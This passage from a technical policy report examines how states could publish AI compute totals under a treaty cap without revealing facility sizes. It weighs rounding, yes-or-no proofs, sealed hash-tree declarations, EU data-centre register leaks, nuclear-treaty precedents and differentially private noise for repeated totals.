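State A could instead always round up. As long as the cap is a multiple of 100, a state with 2,240 would publish 2,300 and reveal its breach, while a state with exactly 2,200 would still look compliant. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the state had rounded correctly. But the change between rounds would be just as uncertain as before, so the verifier might not notice if State A had diverted a shipment of 50 or 100 on its way to a declared facility.

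Rounding also hides less over time if rivals know how much a state is adding. Suppose State A started at 2,000 and opened one building every quarter, and its rivals knew that each building held 30. If it rounded to the nearest hundred, it would publish its totals of 2,000, 2,030 and 2,060 as 2,000, 2,000 and 2,100. The second figure shows that the starting total was below 2,020, since otherwise the second total would have rounded up. The third shows that the starting total was at least 1,990. These three declarations narrow the range of possible starting totals from 100 to 30, and ten would narrow it to 10.

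If a group published rounded figures for each member and for the whole group, the members' figures might not add up to the total. Castro describes controlled rounding, which adjusts the figures so that they do. In an example that rounds to multiples of 5, a total of 309 becomes 315 rather than 310 because the rounded parts add up to 315. If 309 were a group's compute and its cap were 310, the published figure would exceed the cap even though the group had stayed under it.

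### Yes or no

A state could publish no number and prove only that its total is under the cap. The cryptography in the first section already proves this, so the state would only need to leave the total out of the public part. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes similar proofs to show that a country is within a treaty's limits while its warhead data stay secret.

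If State A answered "yes" in all four rounds, its rivals would have no totals to subtract. They would learn that no facility holds more than 2,200, but not when or where State A had expanded. This protection depends on the question staying the same. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Implementing age verification with Danish digital identity wallet* describes an app that can prove whether its user is over a given age, such as 13, 15, 16 or 18, without showing a date of birth. A 15-year-old would pass the first two limits but not the others, so a website that asked about all four would know the user was 15.

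An attacker who chooses the questions can do much better. Dhondt (2024) and other researchers at KU Leuven found that six dating apps leaked their users' precise locations. According to TechRadar's *Privacy flaw in top dating apps could have revealed user location*, the researchers started from a rough estimate of a user's location, then moved away in each of three directions until the app no longer showed the user as within range. The three points at which the answer changed gave the location to within two metres.

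A rival could find State A's total in the same way, by halving the range with each question. Suppose the rival knows only that the total in round 2 is between 0 and 4,000, and can ask whether the total is at most a given level.

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2,000? | No | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| At most 3,000? | Yes | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| At most 2,500? | Yes | 2,000 to 2,500 |
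| At most 2,250? | Yes | 2,000 to 2,250 |
| At most 2,125? | Yes | 2,000 to 2,125 |
| At most 2,062.5? | No | 2,062.5 to 2,125 |

Six questions have narrowed a range of 4,000 to about 63. Four more would narrow it to about 4, and 22 questions in total would give the total to within a single H100-equivalent.

No government would agree to answer 22 yes-or-no questions about its total, but a treaty could unintentionally require answers to several of them. If it required extra inspections above 1,500 and advance notice of construction above 2,000, and set a cap of 2,200, State A's status under these rules in round 2 would show that it held between 2,000 and 2,200. If the cap fell by 100 every quarter, a state that had stopped building would eventually have to answer "no" when asked whether it was under the cap, or retire chips. Either would show that its total had been within 100 of the new cap.

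State A could refuse to answer at any other level, since only State A can produce the proofs. But if it proved that it was under 2,200 and then declined to prove that it was under 2,100, its rivals would infer that its total was at least 2,100. It would be safer for the treaty to fix one level in advance and allow no other questions about the same date.

Even a single fixed question can't hide much if the cap is binding, meaning that the state would build more if it could. A rival can then guess that the total is close to the cap before State A says anything. A rival that assumed 2,200 would be 10 per cent too high in round 1, 4 per cent in round 2, 1 per cent in round 3 and exactly right in round 4.

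Such a guess is also accurate enough to be useful when combined with outside estimates. With independent errors, the exact total cut the rival's uncertainty about Facility 1 from ±236 to ±107. If the rival instead guessed the total from the cap, with a standard deviation of 100, its uncertainty would fall to ±130. The cap stated in the treaty would give the rival most of the benefit of the exact total. A yes-or-no answer therefore best protects states far below the cap, whose compliance is least in doubt.

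The verifier also can no longer check a declared total against the sum of its own estimates. With only a "yes", it has grounds for suspicion only if those estimates add up to more than the cap. States could recover some of this ability by pairing an exact hidden check with a noisy public figure, an option discussed later.

### Sealed declarations

A state could also declare everything at the start but reveal it in stages. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a scheme, designed for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites, while North Korea had reason to fear that the United States could use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed.

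The scheme uses a cryptographic hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint of a message. Nobody can feasibly recover the message from its hash or find another message with the same hash. With four sites, the state calculates a hash for each. It joins the hashes of Sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for Sites 3 and 4, then joins and hashes those two results to get a single top hash. It publishes only the top hash.

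To open the entry for Site 4 later, the state reveals that site's data, the hash of Site 3 and the joint hash of Sites 1 and 2. Anyone can then recalculate the top hash and confirm that the original declaration contained this exact entry. The other entries stay secret. Each entry must contain a random number, or a rival could hash every plausible size for a facility until it found a match.

Philippe and colleagues also wanted the United States to be able to check for undeclared sites. They laid a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over North Korea and gave every point its own entry, even though they expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If American intelligence suspected a place, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry was empty, inspectors would visit the place to check. A state that expects such challenges has a reason to declare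 everything at the start.

The state can also split a site's data into sealed layers and open them separately. North Korea could reveal a storage site's location first and the number of warheads there just before an inspection. The locations of large AI data centres are often public already, so the layer worth keeping sealed would be the number of chips.

Inspectors would learn most by choosing entries at random. If one of State A's ten entries were false, an inspector who opened three would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Philippe and colleagues expect that a state may prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites that are already known.

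Opening entries makes a published total more revealing. If State A opened Facilities 2 to 10 in round 1, inspectors could subtract their combined 1,100 from the total of 2,000 and get Facility 1's exact size without opening its entry. If State A had proved only that its total was under the cap, inspectors would know only that Facility 1 held at most 1,100. Sealed declarations therefore work better with a yes-or-no answer than with an exact total.

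For regular rounds, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign each new top hash together with a hash of the previous signed one. State A then couldn't secretly change any earlier declaration, such as its round 2 declaration after inspectors found a problem in round 4. This would also make delayed publication less risky for the verifier, who could be sure that the figures released a year later were the ones State A had originally sealed.

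The seals would have to hold for years, and hash functions are sometimes broken. Researchers have made two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A state that could do this in advance might seal two versions of an entry and later open whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues propose combining several hash functions, so that each side can choose one it trusts and the seal holds as long as at least one remains secure.

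The earlier *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) dealt more directly with caps, since its purpose was to confirm upper limits on the number of warheads. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, applies sealed declarations to a limit on missiles in silos. A state would commit to the limit without a treaty partner, and a public random number generator would choose which silos it had to show were empty. Satellites could confirm this, but they can't count the chips in a data centre, so a state that opened a sealed compute entry would still need to let inspectors into the building.

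## How existing reporting regimes publish totals

Some governments already collect secret figures on a schedule and publish only their sum. The regime closest to a compute declaration is the European Union's data-centre register, which took its first reports in 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report once a year. Because the scheme is part of EU energy policy, operators report electricity, water and waste heat rather than chips. A rival could still use these figures to estimate chip counts, because Epoch AI's method starts from a site's IT power.

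Each operator submits the site's name, owner, municipality and opening month, along with its IT power, floor area, energy use and water use. National governments can see the entries for their own territory, and the Commission can see all of them. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public sees how many sites reported in each country, how many fall into each size band, and the country's totals for IT power, energy and water. It also sees average ratios such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use.

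The regulation withholds an average for a type of data centre or a size band if the category contains fewer than three sites. This rule doesn't cover a country's totals or its average across all sites. The regulation also doesn't limit how much of a total may come from one site.

### Countries with one or two reporting sites

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) published the results of the first round. Four countries had only one reporting site each, and Luxembourg had only two.

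| Country | Sites | IT power (MW) | Energy (GWh) | Water (m³) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 1 | 0.88 | 7.71 | 280 | 1.38 |
| Hungary | 1 | 0.53 | 6.52 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Latvia | 1 | 0.70 | 6.30 | 60 | 1.40 |
| Malta | 1 | 0.64 | 7.95 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 11.20 | 53.22 | 12,279 | 1.37 |

Each of the first four rows is a single data centre's confidential report, and an outsider can check it for mistakes. Dividing the Croatian site's energy use by its PUE and by the 8,760 hours in a year shows that its computers drew about 640 kilowatts on average, or 72 per cent of their installed power. The same calculation for the Maltese site gives 101 per cent, so at least one of its figures is probably wrong.

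The Commission describes the data as anonymised, and this is partly true. It estimates that Latvia has 25 data centres, so a reader can't tell from the table which one reported. The site is also small, with enough power for fewer than 500 H100s. But this protection exists only because most operators failed to report. A compute treaty would need a complete list, and the rivals would already know where the largest sites were.

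Withholding one country's total would not have concealed it. Anyone could subtract the other countries' totals from the EU total for IT power, 3,738.86 megawatts, and recover the missing figure to within a small rounding error.

Luxembourg's total reveals more when combined with the size bands. One of its two sites is in the band from 1 to 2 megawatts and the other is above 10. Since the two add up to 11.20 megawatts, the larger must have between 10.0 and 10.2. Each operator can also subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly.

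Requiring at least three sites before publishing a total would have protected Luxembourg but not Bulgaria, which had exactly three. One Bulgarian site has between 0.5 and 1 megawatt, one between 1 and 2, and one between 2 and 10. Their total is 4.11 megawatts, and the two smaller sites must have at least 1.5 between them, so the largest has between 2 and 2.61.

### Belgium's largest site

Sixteen Belgian sites reported a total IT power of 236.13 megawatts. That is enough contributors to meet any ordinary minimum, but only one site is above 10 megawatts, and the bands limit how much power the others can have.

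| Size band | Sites | Least they can hold (MW) | Most they can hold (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 MW | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 MW | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 MW | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 to 10 MW | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| **All four bands** | **14** | **15.2** | **61** |

The sixteenth site gave no figure for its power, so it presumably adds nothing to the total. The largest site therefore has between 175 and 221 megawatts, or at least 74 per cent of the country's total. That is well above the 60 per cent limit that the US Economic Research Service applied to a single respondent's share. If the site held only H100s, it would have between 120,000 and 152,000 of them. Without the size bands, a reader would have known only that the largest site had at most 236 megawatts.

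Published averages can reveal a figure that was withheld. The Commission withheld the PUE of Belgium's largest size band because it contains only one site. The averages for the three bands from 0.5 to 10 megawatts are 1.44, 1.60 and 1.86, while the national average is 1.15. Since the two smallest sites use too little energy to affect the national average much, the withheld figure must be below 1.15. It must also be at least 1, because a site can't use less energy than its computers do.

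The averages also show what kind of site it is. The PUE is 1.12 for enterprise data centres, which a company runs for its own use, and 1.88 for colocation centres, which rent space to customers with their own servers. The Commission weights its averages by energy use. If other types of site use little energy and *w* is the enterprise sites' share, then

1.12 × *w* + 1.88 × (1 − *w*) = 1.15

and *w* is 96 per cent. The averages for water use per unit of computing energy, 1.334 for enterprise and 0.037 for colocation against 1.28 overall, also give 96 per cent. The largest site is almost certainly an enterprise data centre.

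A compute treaty could avoid this by leaving out size bands and averages and testing the total itself for dominance. It would also need a better definition of a site. Under the EU regulation, each data centre on a campus reports separately, so one campus could count as several contributors.

One article of the EU regulation promises operators confidentiality and an annex requires publication of country totals, but the regulation does not mention that the two can conflict. The US Energy Information Administration did warn companies that its energy-supply data carried the same risk.

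### How far the totals can be trusted

The Commission's totals would be a poor basis for checking a cap. Only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres reported, and six countries supplied no usable data. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late. Many colocation operators didn't have full information about the servers in their buildings because that information belonged to their customers.

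Estonia had data for three sites but supplied only ranges. The Commission left the country out because it could not combine ranges with exact figures. A state that gave ranges in a compute declaration to protect its sites might cause the same problem.

Some of the reported figures are hard to believe. France's total for IT power is 1,311 megawatts and Germany's is 947, but French data centres used only about half as much energy as German ones. If these figures were right, French computers would have drawn about 14 per cent of their installed power, compared with 40 per cent in Germany. One of the Commission's tables gives an average of 17 megawatts per site, which across the roughly 720 sites with valid figures would be more than three times the published EU total. The Commission suspects outliers or confusion over units in some of its data, and found that about a fifth of the sites had reported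 at least one potentially unreliable value.

These errors make differencing less reliable. If one more Latvian site reports next year, the national total could rise because the site is new or because its operator had not reported it before. Neither a rival nor the verifier of a cap could tell which from the total alone.

The regulation also requires operators to report a weighted average if a site's IT power changes during the year. A state that held 2,000 for nine months and 2,600 for three would report 2,150, which is below State A's cap of 2,200 even though it exceeded the cap for a quarter of the year.

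### The dispute over secrecy

The rule that keeps site figures secret has become controversial. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced it to the consultation on the Commission's draft. The December 2023 draft said only that the data should appear in aggregated form. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then both proposed the same new article, which made all information on individual data centres confidential, even in response to freedom-of-information requests. The Commission adopted it almost word for word.

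Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, especially the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that authorities should decide case by case which figures deserve protection. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. According to people close to the matter, it worries that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. That worry is reasonable, but compliance has not been good under secrecy either.

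In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). Journalists at Lighthouse Reports requested the site figures in all 27 member states (*Data Centre Silence*, 2026). In September, Lighthouse Reports announced a complaint to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention and explained it in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026).

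If the critics win, the change in the law would also weaken the secrecy of any compute declaration. The register would replace outside estimates of a site's IT power with the operator's own figure, and a rival that knew the type of chip could then work out the number of chips. A state could encrypt its chip counts perfectly and still have to publish its electricity use under environmental law. How much it had to publish might vary by country. According to the industry association EUDCA, what becomes public about individual sites depends on how each member state puts the directive into national law.

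The Commission has chosen to publish ratings for individual sites. On 21 September 2026 it proposed a common rating scheme, and Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that the European Parliament and Council had two months to comment. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, describes a July draft that would give each site public grades from A to G for its PUE and its water use per unit of computing energy. Both are ratios, so a 1-megawatt site and a 200-megawatt site could have the same label. Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels conceal how much electricity and water each site uses, and a state that wants to hide its computing capacity would benefit from that.

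### Plutonium and nuclear warheads

In the late 1990s, nine countries began sending the International Atomic Energy Agency yearly declarations of their civil plutonium, which the agency publishes. The declarations are voluntary, and the stocks are not subject to a limit. Most of these countries hold tonnes of plutonium and round their figures. China declared 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium at the end of 2016. Its only civil plant for separating plutonium was a pilot facility in Gansu province, so the national total revealed how much that plant had produced. China then stopped submitting declarations.

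New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. Twice a year the two governments exchanged detailed data on their missiles, bombers and bases. They also notified each other of movements, and inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. The public saw much less, mainly three totals for each side: deployed warheads, deployed missiles and bombers, and all launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

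Analysts could still break down the totals. In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 warheads on 659 deployed missiles and bombers. About 400 of these were land-based missiles, known to carry one warhead each, and around 50 were bombers. Subtracting both groups leaves about 970 warheads on roughly 210 submarine-launched missiles, or between four and five per missile. The Navy kept the number on each missile secret, but the other figures were known well enough for analysts to calculate the average from the total.

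On the same date Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but the United States still received detailed data and notifications, which it could compare with its own intelligence. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the data and notifications, though it promised to stay within the limits. In January 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might at times have slightly exceeded it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

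### What carries over to compute

New START's limits applied to national totals, but the two sides checked them against detailed figures for each base and missile. Outsiders could see each side's overall position from the public totals, but nobody relied on those totals to detect cheating. The EU may soon check individual data centres against limits too. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027. Checking a site against such a standard would require that site's figures, which the Commission already holds.

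The Commission can hold them because it doesn't compete with the operators and EU law binds every operator. No institution has that authority over the United States and China. Under MIRI's draft treaty, both governments would see the full chip registers, much as New START's parties exchanged their data directly. If states refused to share that data, a zero-knowledge proof could check the arithmetic, but it couldn't replace the inspector who chooses a missile and counts its warheads.

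Inspectors under a compute treaty would have to visit both commercial and military sites. The EU's July draft exempts data centres that support defence and civil protection, which makes sense for an energy label. Under a compute cap, the same exemption would let a state move its excess chips into a military building. New START covered only government-owned weapons, so its negotiators did not have to protect the trade secrets of competing cloud providers.

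Warheads are also easier to count from partial information. Silos and submarines are visible from space, and each type of missile can carry only a limited number of warheads. A data centre can replace its chips with faster ones without any change visible from space.

State A ends its fourth round at 2,200 against a cap of 2,200, much the same position as Russia's in September 2022. The United States could judge Russia's declared total of 1,549 against years of detailed data. State A's rivals would have only the total, a proof that the hidden figures add up to it, and their own rough estimates.

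## Adding random noise to repeated totals

State A could also add a random number to each total before publishing it. Differential privacy is a precise way to measure how much this noise hides, and computer scientists have worked out how to spread the noise over many declaration rounds.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares two versions of the data that differ in one protected item. If the item is a facility, one version could be State A as it is and the other State A without Facility 1. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair *D* and *D*′, in either order, and every set *S* of possible results,

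Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

At an epsilon of 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no published figure may be more than 2.7 times as likely with Facility 1 as without it. A rival that saw a 50 per cent chance that Facility 1 existed could be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the total. The limit would be 52 per cent at an epsilon of 0.1 and 95 per cent at 3. How to choose epsilon in practice is still an open question, according to *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (Digalakis, 2023).

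Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the rival already knows, and no calculation on the published total can weaken it. The statisticians' (*p*,*q*) rule, by contrast, works only if State A guesses correctly how well its rivals can estimate the smaller sites. Differential privacy limits only what the published total adds to a rival's knowledge, so the rival can still estimate a site's compute from other evidence, such as the number of cooling towers.

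### Hiding a facility in one total

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that the total can change when the protected item changes. The Laplace mechanism, as Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2022), in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, define it, draws a random number *r* with probability density

(1/2*b*) × e^(−|*r*|/*b*), where *b* = sensitivity ÷ ε

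The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *b*. To hide all of Facility 1 at an epsilon of 1, State A needs *b* = 900, which gives a standard deviation of about 1,270 on a total of 2,000. The published figure would be off by more than 1,000 about a third of the time and negative about 5 per cent of the time.

This noise hides Facility 1. In the earlier example with independent errors, the exact total cut a rival's uncertainty about Facility 1 from ±236 to ±107. The noisy total would cut it only to ±232. State A could choose a smaller protected step, such as 90, a tenth of Facility 1. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 127, and the rival's uncertainty would be about ±140.

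The Gaussian mechanism uses noise from a bell curve instead. It can't meet the formula exactly, because a very unusual result may be far more than e^ε times as likely under one version of the data. The usual definition therefore adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side. The strength of the protection depends on the ratio

μ = sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the noise

In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) explain μ in terms of how hard a test is. If μ is 1, a rival who knows everything except whether Facility 1 exists, and who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, will detect the facility at most 26 per cent of the time.

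### Why the size limit must be public

So far the noise has been scaled to Facility 1's true size, so anyone who knew that the scale was 900 at an epsilon of 1 would know that the largest facility held 900. State A could try to keep the scale secret, but its rivals could estimate it from the scatter of the published totals. Perrier, Asghar and Kaafar (2018), in *Private Continual Release of Real-Valued Data Streams*, make the same point about using the largest value seen so far as the limit.

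The treaty therefore has to set a limit on facility size that doesn't depend on the data. If it capped single sites at 1,000, State A's noise would have a standard deviation of 1,414. Without such a cap, the only safe limit might be the national cap of 2,200, which would raise the standard deviation to 3,111. A common limit would be worse for small countries. With a limit of 1,000, the standard deviation would be more than four times the 316 that Norway's two large campuses are likely to hold. A lower limit for Norway alone would reveal something about Norway.

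The state could set a limit below the size of its largest site and count that site only up to the limit. With a limit of 300, nine of State A's ten facilities would count in full, but Facility 1 would count as 300 and the total would fall to 1,400 before any noise is added.

Perrier and colleagues found a way to estimate a good limit from the first part of a data stream without breaking the guarantee. It improved accuracy by a factor of 3.5 on about 50 million train journeys and by a factor of 9 on supermarket purchases. The method works because nearly all journeys and purchases are far smaller than the largest conceivable one, so cutting the rare large values down to the limit changes the total little. Facility 1 is also a rare large value, but it holds 45 per cent of State A's total, so cutting it down could change that total substantially.

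Schmutte (2020), in *Formal Privacy in Census Data*, describes a compromise used in the Opportunity Atlas, which maps how American children's later earnings vary by neighbourhood. Its researchers calculated how sensitive each neighbourhood's figure was to one person's data, then scaled the noise everywhere to the most sensitive case. This does not satisfy differential privacy, but the noise scale is at least based on many neighbourhoods. A compute declaration with a single national total would have only one list to base it on, so the noise scale would reveal that list's sensitivity.

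### Who draws the noise

If several members publish a joint total with added noise, whoever draws the noise can subtract it. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy*, study methods in which every party adds a small share of noise and only the sum of the shares protects the data. These methods work well with secure addition because nobody has to know the full noise.

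Gaussian noise is the simplest kind to split among operators. If ten operators want combined noise with a standard deviation of 100, each adds noise with a standard deviation of 32. Three operators who pooled their shares could subtract them, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 84. Harrison and Manurangsi's two methods produce noise similar to Laplace noise but in whole numbers, which suits modular arithmetic. Both are designed for low error when epsilon is large.

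### How protection wears out

Suppose State A holds 2,000 in every round and adds fresh Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1,273 each time. A rival can average the published totals, which reduces the standard deviation to 367 after 12 rounds and 127 after 100. The formal guarantee also weakens, because the epsilons add up. Twelve rounds at an epsilon of 1 give a combined epsilon of 12, which means a result may be about 163,000 times as likely with Facility 1 as without it.

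To keep the combined epsilon at 1 over 12 rounds, State A would have to use an epsilon of 1/12 in each round. That would multiply the noise scale by 12 and raise the standard deviation to about 15,300, more than seven times State A's total.

With Gaussian noise, the combined μ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the squares of μ add up. Twelve rounds with a μ of 1 each have a combined μ of √12, or about 3.5, and the rival in the earlier test would detect Facility 1 about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent after a single round. To bring the combined μ back to 1, State A needs noise 3.5 times as large in each round. The rival could then learn only as much from averaging the 12 totals as from a single total with the original noise.

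State A also has to know how many rounds there will be. If it planned for 12 and the parties extended the treaty, it would have to stop publishing or accept a weaker guarantee.

Drawing the noise once and reusing it in every round would prevent a rival from averaging it out, but the noise would cancel when the rival subtracted one total from the next, again giving exactly 120, 60 and 20. Better methods reuse only part of the earlier noise.

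### Continual release

Computer scientists study this problem in the continual-release model. Data arrive in *T* rounds, and the publisher gives an updated result after each one. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of results. State A's totals are running sums, so its data can be written as a list of changes: 2,000 in round 1, then 120, 60 and 20.

Suppose the treaty lasts four years, or 16 quarterly rounds, and the noise has to hide one change of up to 120 in any round. With a single release and a μ of 1, that takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 120. State A could add such noise to each change and publish the sum of the noisy changes so far. Each change then affects only one noisy figure, but after 16 rounds the total contains 16 separate errors, with a combined standard deviation of √16 × 120 = 480. If State A instead added fresh noise to each total, a change in round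 1 would appear in all 16 totals, so every total would also need noise with a standard deviation of 480.

The binary tree mechanism adds noise to sums over blocks of rounds. Perrier and colleagues give an example with eight rounds, where the blocks are each single round, each pair, each group of four and all eight. The total after seven rounds is the sum of three noisy blocks (rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7), so it combines three errors instead of the seven that would come from adding up single rounds.

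Over 16 rounds each change appears in five blocks, so the noise on each block must be √5 times as large. The worst total, in round 15, combines four blocks, which multiplies the error by another √4. The combined factor is √20, or about 4.5, which is worse than either simple method. The tree becomes more accurate than both at 32 rounds, or eight years of quarterly declarations. Its error also varies from round to round. The round 16 total needs only one block, so its error is half that of round 15. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022), in *Constant matters*, warn that such jumps make results hard to interpret. They give the example of a heart monitor that might or might not send an alarm depending on which of two neighbouring moments it reports.

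### Factorisation

All three methods are special cases of a factorisation. Let *x* be the list of changes and *M* a square table of numbers, with one row for each round, that has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying *M* by *x* gives the running totals. The publisher finds two tables *L* and *R* whose product is *M*, draws a list of independent Gaussian errors *z*, and publishes

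*L*(*Rx* + *z*) = *Mx* + *Lz*

The columns of *R* show how strongly each change affects the figures that need noise, and the rows of *L* show how the errors add up in each total. The worst error is the noise needed for one change, multiplied by the lengths of the longest row of *L* and the longest column of *R*, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If both tables have zeros above the diagonal, no total depends on future data, so the state can publish each total as the data arrive.

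Fichtenberger and colleagues use the same table for *L* and *R*. Multiplying this table by itself gives *M*. Its entries are 1 on the diagonal, 1/2 on the diagonal just below, then 3/8, 5/16 and so on. With 16 rounds, the squares of the entries in the first column add up to about 1.94. The longest row and the longest column each have a length of about √1.94, and multiplying these lengths gives a worst error of about 1.94 times the noise needed for one change.

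| Method, over 16 rounds | Worst error, in units of the noise for one change | Worst error if the change is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on each total | 4.0 | 480 |
| Noise on each change, then add up | 4.0 | 480 |
| Binary tree | 4.5 | 537 |
| Square-root factorisation | 1.9 | 233 |

State A would add a fresh error to each total, plus half of the previous round's fresh error, 3/8 of the one before that, and so on. Suppose the first four fresh errors were 100, −60, 40 and 20.

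| Round | True total | Noise | Published total | True change | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 | – | – |
| 2 | 2,120 | −60 + 50 = −10 | 2,110 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 40 − 30 + 37.5 = 47.5 | 2,228 | 60 | 118 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 20 + 20 − 22.5 + 31.25 = 48.75 | 2,249 | 20 | 21 |

The square-root method suits a compute treaty well, because the verifier cares about the totals and rivals most want the changes. If State A added noise to each change separately, the standard deviation would be 120 for the published changes and 480 for the last total. With the square-root method, it is about 190 for the changes and 233 for the last total. But State A appears to be over its cap in rounds 3 and 4, which the next section discusses.

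The method also allows more frequent declarations with little loss of accuracy. Over 100 rounds, or 25 years, the worst error would rise only from 1.9 to about 2.5 units, compared with 10 units if noisy changes were added up. If State A declared every day for four years, the worst error would be about 3.4 units. Daily declarations would also leave a state far less time to exceed its cap between rounds.

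### How much better the methods could get

The square-root method is close to the best that a factorisation can do. Fichtenberger and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error by the mathematician Roy Mathias, which is about 1.45 units for 16 rounds. For any number of rounds from 32 to many trillions, their guaranteed error is less than half a unit above his bound.

A different kind of method might still do better than the tree mechanism, whose error grows in proportion to (log *T*)². But the mechanism's inventors proved that, under the strict formula without δ, the worst error of any method must grow at least in proportion to log *T*. These growth rates leave out constant factors, so they are of little use for a treaty with 16 rounds, where the tree does worse than simply adding up.

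Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner (2023), in *Differentially Private Data Structures under Continual Observation for Histograms and Related Queries*, build on a method whose error depends mostly on the size of the count and much less on the number of rounds. The method groups rounds together until enough has changed before updating the result. This helps when most rounds bring no change, as might happen with daily declarations, but it would do little for quarterly ones, since State A changes in every round.

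Running totals also need less noise than some other statistics. Jain and colleagues prove that when the largest of many sums is published every round, the worst-case error is greater than for a single release by a factor that grows roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds. A treaty that published the number of facilities using the most common chip model each quarter could therefore need far more noise than one that published the total. The mechanisms they analyse keep their privacy guarantee even if an adversary chooses each round's data after seeing the earlier results. A treaty would need this because State A and its rivals would react to each noisy total.

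### Hiding one change or a facility throughout

Computer scientists distinguish event-level privacy, which hides what happens in one round, from user-level privacy, which hides everything one participant contributes over all rounds. In State A, event-level privacy would hide Facility 2's expansion of 120, while user-level privacy would hide Facility 2 itself.

Noise that hides a change of 120 does little to hide Facility 1, which entered the list of changes in round 1 with 900, or 7.5 times the protected step. Its μ is therefore 7.5, and a rival that knew every other change could tell whether Facility 1 existed, with an error rate of about one in 11,000.

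To hide a facility throughout, State A has to limit the sum of the facility's changes, counting both additions and retirements. How those changes are spread over time doesn't matter. If the facility grows to 900 in nine steps of 100, its effect on the figures that need noise can't exceed that of a single step of 900, because the effects of the steps can at most add up. A facility that grew to 900, retired it all and later rebuilt it would need three times as much protection, since its changes add up to 2,700.

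| What the noise hides, over 16 rounds | Protected step | Worst error, square-root method, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a facility of 900 | 90 | 175 |
| One change | 120 | 233 |
| A whole facility | 900 | 1,750 |

Even the best of these methods therefore can't hide State A's largest facility while keeping the published total useful. Hiding only a small part of the facility distorts the total much less, and statisticians who work with business data have come to a similar conclusion.

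### Protecting a percentage

In 2017, Haney and others published what Webb and colleagues consider one of the earliest formal methods for protecting business data. Haney's team used US Census Bureau data on 11 million jobs at 527,000 employers and found that standard differential privacy added too much noise for the results to be useful.

Schmutte explains that adding only enough noise to hide one worker lets a reader calculate an employer's size almost exactly. Adding enough to hide an entire employer protects everything, but he calls the resulting data quality "atrocious". The compromise treats two versions of the data as neighbours if one employer's size differs by at most a set proportion α. An employer with *x* workers must be hard to distinguish from the same employer with any number up to (1 + α)*x*, or *x* + 1 if that is larger.

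The sensitivity of a total is then α times the size of the largest employer, which still has no upper limit. But if one employer grows by a factor of 1 + α, the total grows by at most the same factor, so its logarithm changes by at most log(1 + α). The publisher can add Laplace noise to the logarithm and convert the result back. For State A's total of 2,000, with α at 0.1 and an epsilon of 1, the typical error would be about 13 per cent, or 270. Another method, smooth sensitivity, bases the scale of the noise on the size of the largest employer, but lets that scale change only gradually between neighbouring versions of the data, so that the scale itself reveals little. It adds less noise when no employer dominates the total.

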